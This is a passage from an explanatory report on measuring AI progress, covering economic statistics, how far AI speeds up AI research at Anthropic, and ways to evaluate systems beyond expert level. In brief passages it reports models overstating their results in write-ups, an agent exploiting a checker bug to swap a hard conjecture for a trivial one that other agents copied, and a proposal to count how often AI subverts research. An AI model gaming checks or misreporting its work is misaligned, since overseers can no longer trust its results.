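GDP adds up what people and organisations spend on final goods and services, so it leaves out most of the value of anything free. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured spending on legal services falls by $300, even if the will is just as good. GDP recovers if the person spends the $300 on something else, but it still leaves out the value of the will.

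Falling prices cause a different error. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to estimate how much people bought. Suppose spending on AI stays level for a year while its price, adjusted for quality, halves. Real purchases have doubled, but if the index showed prices falling by only 10%, statisticians would report growth of 11%.

Nordhaus gives a good reason not to blame too much on this error. If a law firm buys AI that is better than the statistics suggest, the firm's output should rise without any visible cause, so bad measurement of AI would show up as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use it. Nordhaus looked for such growth outside information technology up to 2014 and did not find it to be widespread. This check works for tools that businesses buy, if statisticians measure those businesses' output properly, but not for free services that people use at home.

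Delays can also make productivity figures misleading. A hospital that spends a year redesigning its work around AI pays for staff time now and gets the benefits later. Statisticians mostly don't count the new procedures as an investment, so productivity first looks worse than it is and later looks better than it is. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, and the harvest Brynjolfsson describes is its rising part. The theory is plausible, but it means low productivity is consistent with both success and failure. Evidence that firms have changed how they work would help tell the two apart.

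GDP can also exaggerate AI's benefits. Building a data centre adds to investment, and so to GDP, before its computers have done any useful work.

### Energy and industrial capacity

Toner prefers indicators such as energy use, because some people who have thought hard about transformative AI expect that huge changes might not produce startling economic statistics. A kilowatt-hour means the same thing every year, so electricity use doesn't need to be adjusted for quality. It also doesn't rely on comparisons with human performance.

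Growth rates in physical quantities are also easy to compare as doubling times. Something that grows by a proportion *g* each year doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 23 years at 3% annual growth and just under four years at Nordhaus's 20%. One of Toner's examples of an unmistakable milestone is civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, which would mean doubling every 3.6 months.

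Nothing like this was visible in mid-2026. Stanford's tracker rated growth in American primary energy use as neutral and showed only a slight increase in electricity generation.

Energy use measures what AI consumes, however, and gains in efficiency can make it a poor guide to what AI achieves. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. Better algorithms could likewise let AI do far more research on the same electricity. Power use could also soar because companies were training models that few people then used. Electricity use is therefore a good measure of a physical build-out but could miss a transformation that happened mostly in software.

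The doubling time of industrial capacity measures how quickly machines, factories and power plants can produce more of themselves. A shortage of workers limits the pace if people have to do part of the work, but if robots and AI can do all of it, each new factory can help build the next. Stanford tracks this possibility indirectly by measuring the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that no step in the chain needs human labour. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

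A change in this indicator would be very hard to explain away, but it would come late. The indicator would also have to cover the whole world, because a boom in one country's robot factories could depend on parts from another. American manufacturing shows no sign of such a boom so far. Its output has grown by 0.1% a year since late 2019, and at that rate it would take about 700 years to double.

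## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

National productivity statistics may take years to reflect a change in AI, but the speed of AI research could change first. If AI helps researchers build better AI, new models arrive sooner, and prices, adoption and employment change only afterwards. People who disagree about AGI therefore tend to care about the speed of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change but still want early warning of runaway self-improvement, and Toner counts the automation of AI research among the milestones that could matter.

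### The feedback condition

AI already contributes to AI research, so some feedback exists. Its importance depends on whether it outweighs diminishing returns, which arise because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

The simplest case is a company with a fixed number of chips in which AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Suppose the company's research capacity doubles *r* times whenever its total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of capacity then takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before. The numerator is the growth in the effort that a doubling needs, and the 2 is the growth in the capacity that supplies it. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take this long:

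| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, which means each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of research capacity. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so something would have to lower *r* before then. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two obstacles. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months. They think both would slow progress but might not stop the acceleration, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster.

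At real companies, people still do part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for this with a more general condition:

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage increase in new improvements when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, *b* is the percentage increase in new improvements when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage increase in AI's capability when algorithms are 1% better. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* has been well below 1. If *a* were 0.3 and *c* were 0.5, *b* would have to be more than 1.4 for *a* + *bc* to exceed 1.

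Outsiders can observe some of the quantities involved. Benchmarks track capability, and the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, *b*, is the hardest to observe. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, call it the most uncertain link in the chain.

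Their paper makes a rough attempt anyway. It finds that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%, and that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 3.3 each year, but the condition requires a factor of 7. The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it may be too high. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

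Progress can be very fast even when the condition isn't met. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that research can speed up without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Companies that learn from each other's improvements could meet the condition together even if none meets it alone, so a study of one laboratory could miss it.

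### From lines of code to faster progress

Claims about AI research often mix up four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI does without people, the uplift per researcher, and the speed-up of overall progress. The share of code is the easiest to measure. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

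This figure implies little about overall progress. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now does all of it instantly. Because of the bottleneck effect described earlier, the researcher's output at most doubles. Experiments also need chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested the rough formula

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

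With the same chips, doubling the output of labour makes research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. So in this example, a rise from 0% to 100% in AI's share of the code speeds up research by only 46%. If researchers spent as long checking the code as they once spent writing it, AI's share would still be 100%, but research would be no faster.

The amount of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, calculates that if coding was half the job and the rest got no faster, the eightfold rise would give an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8, under one standard economic model. Greenblatt's formula converts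 that to a research speed-up of 1.8.

An eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with the strict bottleneck in the first example, because a researcher whose other work had only doubled would have no use for eight times the code. Either the bottleneck is less strict or much of the extra code has little value. Kwa gives examples of low-value code from METR, where he works, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. A small METR trial gave a central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines, which would lower Kwa's uplift figure to about 2.

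The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are uncertain too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a decade of data from four AI laboratories to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Its two models produced conflicting estimates.

### Can AI do research without people?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, directly tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models were given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

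Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a human idea that had worked. Many research ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched the method either. The inflated write-ups are a more serious problem, because a company can't hand over its research to a system whose conclusions someone has to check each time. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show whether AI had become more inventive.

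Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test in July 2026, which *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing equipment and a budget of thousands of dollars to spend on it. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working, and lost track of their instructions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach, but the scores are low enough that these two attempts were almost certainly poor.

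AI has done better at more routine parts of the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague prompt. This automated a research task, but Sol applied known methods rather than finding a new one.

Counting the tasks or discoveries that AI handles alone can also exaggerate its contribution. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick only the low-hanging apples. Suppose AI finds 80 of a laboratory's 100 improvements, but people could have found those 80 in a fifth of the time they would need to find all 100. The laboratory could report that AI made 80% of its discoveries, although AI sped up the work by only 25%.

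### How much faster people work

The best way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects and did some with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

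| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

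The trial therefore became less reliable as the tools became more useful. METR suggests shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Both would make it easier to keep the people who benefit most from AI, though fixed tasks would be less like their usual work.

Surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but they depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. These answers can both be correct, though value is closer to what matters for progress. For example, AI might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher days, even though the project hardly needed one.

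Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each new model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives figures of 2x for Opus 4.6 and 4x for Mythos Preview, and cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true increase in labour productivity was nearer 1.6x. By the autumn, informal staff reports had reached about 12x.

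In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The surveys published with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and in a survey of that size one answer is more than 5% of the total. METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

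### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The speed-up of overall progress is the measure closest to the feedback condition. The most ambitious attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

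METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the most recent internal models, was about 1.7.

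The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores were analysed, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is the scores catching up with those abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All of these ratios are calculated from index points, and a different scale of capability could change them.

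METR then had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate gives 1.3.

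A new training method can also speed up progress in a way that looks like AI automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes much of the progress from the first reasoning models, so they are less likely to explain a second acceleration. But companies could have found another such method since, and outsiders would have trouble telling its effects from those of AI doing more of the research.

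As a check, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much uplift per researcher doubling the rate of progress would require. If better algorithms and more training computation each contributed half of progress before, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three, then squares it because experiments need chips as well as researchers. This gives a required uplift of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

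| Estimate | Uplift per researcher | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's requirement for a doubling | 3.5 | 2 |
| Cotra's requirement for a doubling | About 10 | 2 |

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is less reassuring because self-reports have a poor record and Kwa needed only 3.5 for a similar doubling. Cotra and Kwa both work at METR, and the paper on the feedback condition also has a lead author from METR, so much of the public analysis of this question comes from one organisation, though its members disagree in print.

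### From one laboratory to shorter forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had already shortened its forecasts earlier in 2026. It moved one author's median date for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizons. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

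The next change, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, was much larger. All the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was the estimated speed-up at one laboratory.

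In a model where automation feeds back into progress, the current speed-up can be used to estimate when later stages will arrive, because it indicates how far the process has got. In the spring, Todd wrote that the group's default model put a speed-up of 1.2 about two years before a takeoff, a period of extremely rapid gains. A speed-up of 2 would put Anthropic much further along in that process. It was also higher than well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. It is reasonable to expect the later stages sooner when a measurement is well above the forecasts.

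How much sooner depends on whether the acceleration continues. METR's study ended 14 months before the end of 2027. In that time, Anthropic would make about 20 months' worth of progress at a steady 1.4 times the old pace, or 28 months' worth at a steady 2 times. If the pace started at 2 times and doubled every year, it would make about 43 months' worth. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which supports the doubling scenario, but a single doubling doesn't show that another will follow.

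The forecast also requires an estimate of how much progress is still needed, which a measure of speed doesn't provide. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are more relevant here, because models failed in them at the judgement and invention that the best researchers are valued for. Those models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and 28 months of progress at the old pace might be enough to fix their weaknesses, but nobody has measured whether it is. METR's evidence therefore justifies moving forecasts earlier, but it is much weaker support for 2027 in particular.

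### The evidence inside the companies

Readers of METR's assessment can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which evidence is missing, but not whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

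Small differences in disclosure matter most near a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at AI doubling the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company's public risk report said that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

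Companies have reasons to overstate or understate these numbers. A high figure might attract investors, while a low one might help a company avoid new rules or delay its own safety commitments. Publishing useful details could also help competitors. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, because everyone benefits when a laboratory shares its data but the disadvantages fall on that laboratory alone. They suggest common standards for monitoring, agreed through voluntary commitments or with a government's help.

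Companies could publish some useful figures without revealing much about how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people, data and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the research process. It also recommends that companies compare gains in safety research with gains in capabilities research, because a speed-up would be more dangerous if safety research lagged behind.

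None of these metrics is reliable alone. For instance, the share of spending that goes to computing should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a company simply bought more chips. If headcount fell at the same time, automation would be a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a single laboratory pulling far ahead of the rest.

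## Measuring systems that surpass human experts

In July 2026, the researchers who reviewed AI agents' attempts at two unpublished papers could explain what was wrong with the attempts because they knew the subject better than the agents did. Evaluators lose that advantage when a system surpasses them, and around that point answer keys, expert graders and human baselines all become unreliable or too expensive.

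### What fails above expert level

Answer keys contain their authors' mistakes. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 scans as cancerous or clear and get 950 right. A system that reproduces all their labels, including the 50 wrong ones, scores 100%. A better system that gets 990 right must disagree with them on at least 40 scans, so it scores 96% at most, and a hospital that chose by score would buy the worse system. A benchmark with an error-free key stays useful for longer, but systems eventually reach the maximum score.

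Experts can grade work that has no answer key, but they are slow. For its October test, First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems' work on ten problems. That took at least 1.2 days of expert time per solution, for problems with known solutions of 12 pages or less. In the same week, OpenAI published 722 papers of AI-written mathematics, one of them 199 pages long. At First Proof's rate, one person would need about three and a half working years to grade them.

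Experts can't judge some work at all, however much time they have. Manheim gives the example of chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970 grandmasters could have measured a program's strength by grading its moves. By the late 1990s that method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won.

Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires

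2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours,

or 80 working weeks. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, this costs $480,000, and specialists who charge twice as much would bring it close to $1 million. METR uses only the times from successful attempts, so if half the attempts failed after the same number of hours, the bill would double. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate suggests, the cost of timing people on 50 tasks at the edge of AI's ability rises tenfold a year. And a task that nobody can finish has no human time, whatever the budget.

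### Two definitions of superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence of their own and have it solve the problem.

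Nobody could run this as a test. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years would put in 200 million hours. At $150 an hour, the human baseline for one problem would cost $30 billion, and the result would arrive a decade after the model it was meant to assess. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Even then, success on one problem wouldn't show that the system was superhuman in general.

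Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also consider an alternative definition, in which an AI is superintelligent once it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. But it is hard to show that human help makes no difference. Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of tasks alone. To have a good chance of noticing that human help raises this to 91%, evaluators would need the AI to do more than 13,000 tasks alone and as many again with a large group of people. They would still have tried only one way of organising the group. The researchers prefer their first definition for a different reason. They think the alternative makes people sound obsolete, when someone would still have to direct the AI towards work that people find worthwhile.

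A theoretical ideal for measuring such systems is the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many tasks and no procedure can work out how simple each one is. Practical tests have to use a sample of these tasks and mark the answers without relying on human experts.

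### Head-to-head competition

In chess, the rules decide who won, so evaluators don't need to understand a superhuman move. Elo ratings turn the results into a scale. If players A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. After each game, A's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* sets how quickly ratings move. A player 200 points ahead expects to score 0.76. If *K* is 20, a win adds 4.8 points and a loss costs 15.2. Over many games, the ratings settle where the predictions match the results.

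Suppose the best human has a rating of 2,800 and four programs are each 200 points apart.

| Program | Rating | Expected score against the best human | Expected score against the next player down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 76% | 76% |
| B | 3,200 | 91% | 76% |
| C | 3,400 | 97% | 76% |
| D | 3,600 | 99% | 76% |

The difference between programs C and D barely shows in games against the human, but it is easy to see when they play each other. Games between programs are how people know, as Manheim points out, that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue's victory to become far better than the best grandmasters.

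Ratings predict who is likely to beat whom, but don't measure how good anyone is at anything else. Even those predictions can be wrong. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match every time. As with other scales of capability, equal gaps in rating don't necessarily reflect equal gaps in ability.

Evaluators could extend the method to tasks that have real opponents, such as attacking and defending a computer network. It's much less clear how to stage a contest in teaching or town planning. A contest also rewards beating others, and Genewein and colleagues ask what a test of superhuman cooperation would look like.

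### Tests that AI systems set for each other

AI can also write the tests. One system writes a problem and a way to check the answer, other systems try it, and the evaluators keep the problems that separate the systems best. If *k* out of *n* systems solve a problem, it separates *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs of them. With ten systems, a problem that five solve separates 25 of the 45 pairs, one that nine solve separates nine, and one that all ten solve separates none. As the systems improve, the problem-writing system writes harder problems, so the test needn't saturate.

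The setter doesn't always have to be as capable as the systems it tests. It can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which is far easier than finding them. But only certain kinds of problem are easier to set than to solve, and a test made of them could be very narrow. For other problems, the setter has to supply the correct answer, and if its answer is wrong, a better system loses marks, as it would with the radiologists' labels. A problem can also separate systems for reasons nobody cares about, such as whether they have memorised an obscure list, so people still have to decide which differences are important.

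### Compression

A compression test measures how well a system finds patterns. If a system gives the next symbol in a file a probability of *p*, it can store that symbol in −log₂ *p* bits, so

compressed size = the sum of −log₂ *p* over every symbol.

A system that finds no pattern in a file of 1,000 symbols, each one of four letters, gives each letter a probability of 25% and needs 2,000 bits to encode the file. A system that gives the correct letter a probability of 90% each time needs 152 bits, and one that gives it 99% needs about 15. No human has to mark the result, and the score can keep improving long after people stop seeing any pattern.

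When evaluators score a system by how small it can make a file, they have to add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. Otherwise a system could score well by storing a copy of the original in the program. A million digits of pi look random to ordinary compression software, but a short program can generate them, so a system that recognised them could shrink the file to almost nothing. No general method can prove that a shorter version doesn't exist, so evaluators often won't know how far a system is from the best possible score.

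Genewein and colleagues warn that testing how well systems predict human-written material won't usefully distinguish one superhuman system from another. Measurements from nature, or sequences produced by hidden programs, would work better. But even a perfect score on those would only show that a system can find patterns in data it has been given, not that it can choose a good experiment or carry out a plan.

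### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

AI models have quickly saturated mathematics tests with known answers. Problems in Tier 4, the top tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, can take experts weeks. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the tier's 48 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% of those it had, so there was no sign that access had helped that model.

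Evaluators can even use problems that nobody has solved, as long as a solution is easy to check. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians tried for decades without finding one, but a computer can check a proposed matrix almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

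That problem is one of 50 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems, each with its own checking program. By early August 2026, AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. A team of three people and Claude then found the Hadamard matrix.

Even this set has been hard to maintain. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. It later dropped another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. The number of problems counted as solved by AI also depends partly on how Epoch AI labels the solutions. When a team solved a math problem about the Mathieu group M23, one member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI recorded a human solution. In September it added a "human + AI" label for cases where people directed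 the AI but probably wouldn't have succeeded without it.

Solving most open problems requires a general proof rather than an object that a program can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes such proofs checkable by requiring them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Bloom chose 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours.

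The checking software also makes sure that the model has proved the original statement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why this check is useful. AI agents had to prove conjectures for a simulated conference, and one found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

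In the first run of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 Erdős conjectures and four other models solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 17 had been solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from the 722 papers OpenAI released on October 6, produced with an unreleased model and without Epoch AI's limits. The September scores therefore measured what public models could do on a fixed budget, and were a poor guide to how many of the conjectures AI would solve within two months.

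Most announcements of AI proofs leave out the failures, a practice Terence Tao has complained about (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom). OpenAI's October release is more informative because it includes the number of problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had previously announced a success rate of 45%. We can't tell from the two rates whether the model had got better or worse without knowing how hard each set of problems was.

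Ranking open problems in advance helps measure systems that surpass human experts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked them by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and no more than four in any year. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. Counterexamples, which might be easier to find than proofs of general theorems, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

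This is far above the historical rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve an average of about 0.35 problems from a list of 100 every six months. Thirty-two is about 90 times as many. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large.

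An open problem may no longer be a fair test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have learned it in training. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare models only on the conjectures that remained unsolved at the latest training cutoff. That leaves fewer problems each time, and probably harder ones. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion", and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas in case someone else uses AI to finish the work first.

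### Real-world outcomes

Optimisation tasks can still measure progress after AI surpasses human experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much faster AI can make a numerical program run. A person's best effort provides a starting point, and the score can keep rising until the program runs as fast as is physically possible.

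Evaluators can also judge AI systems by outcomes outside the laboratory. They choose a result that people care about, such as accidents per kilometre or patient survival, and compare cases where AI made the decisions with similar cases where it didn't. They don't need to know why a decision was right. Economic indicators measure outcomes across whole industries, but they also reflect adoption, investment and many other factors.

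Better systems are harder to compare because they produce fewer failures to count. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 accidents, one driving system has two and a newer system has one. This shows that both systems are safer than people, but chance could explain the difference between the two systems. Evaluators would need more than ten times as much driving to be reasonably confident that the newer one was safer.

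Some outcomes measure adoption more than ability. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Fields without checkable answers

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof mechanically, and developers can use the same check to train a model on millions of attempts. No such program exists for checking a legal strategy, a school curriculum or a foreign policy. Their results may take years to appear, and there's usually no way to find out what a different choice would have done.

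Some of AI's work in mathematics is also hard to check, and that work looks much less impressive. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but reviewers found its citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The best system, built on Astra, solved nine, but the reviewers still thought its explanations were weak. METR found a similar gap when its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A superhuman record in proving theorems is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model does work that depends on judgement.

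A proof also doesn't show how much it will be worth to anyone else. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thought some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, which is how mathematics has usually become useful. That is a good reason to value the proofs, but we can't tell from a count of solved problems when the benefits will come.

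### Could superhuman ability go unrecognised?

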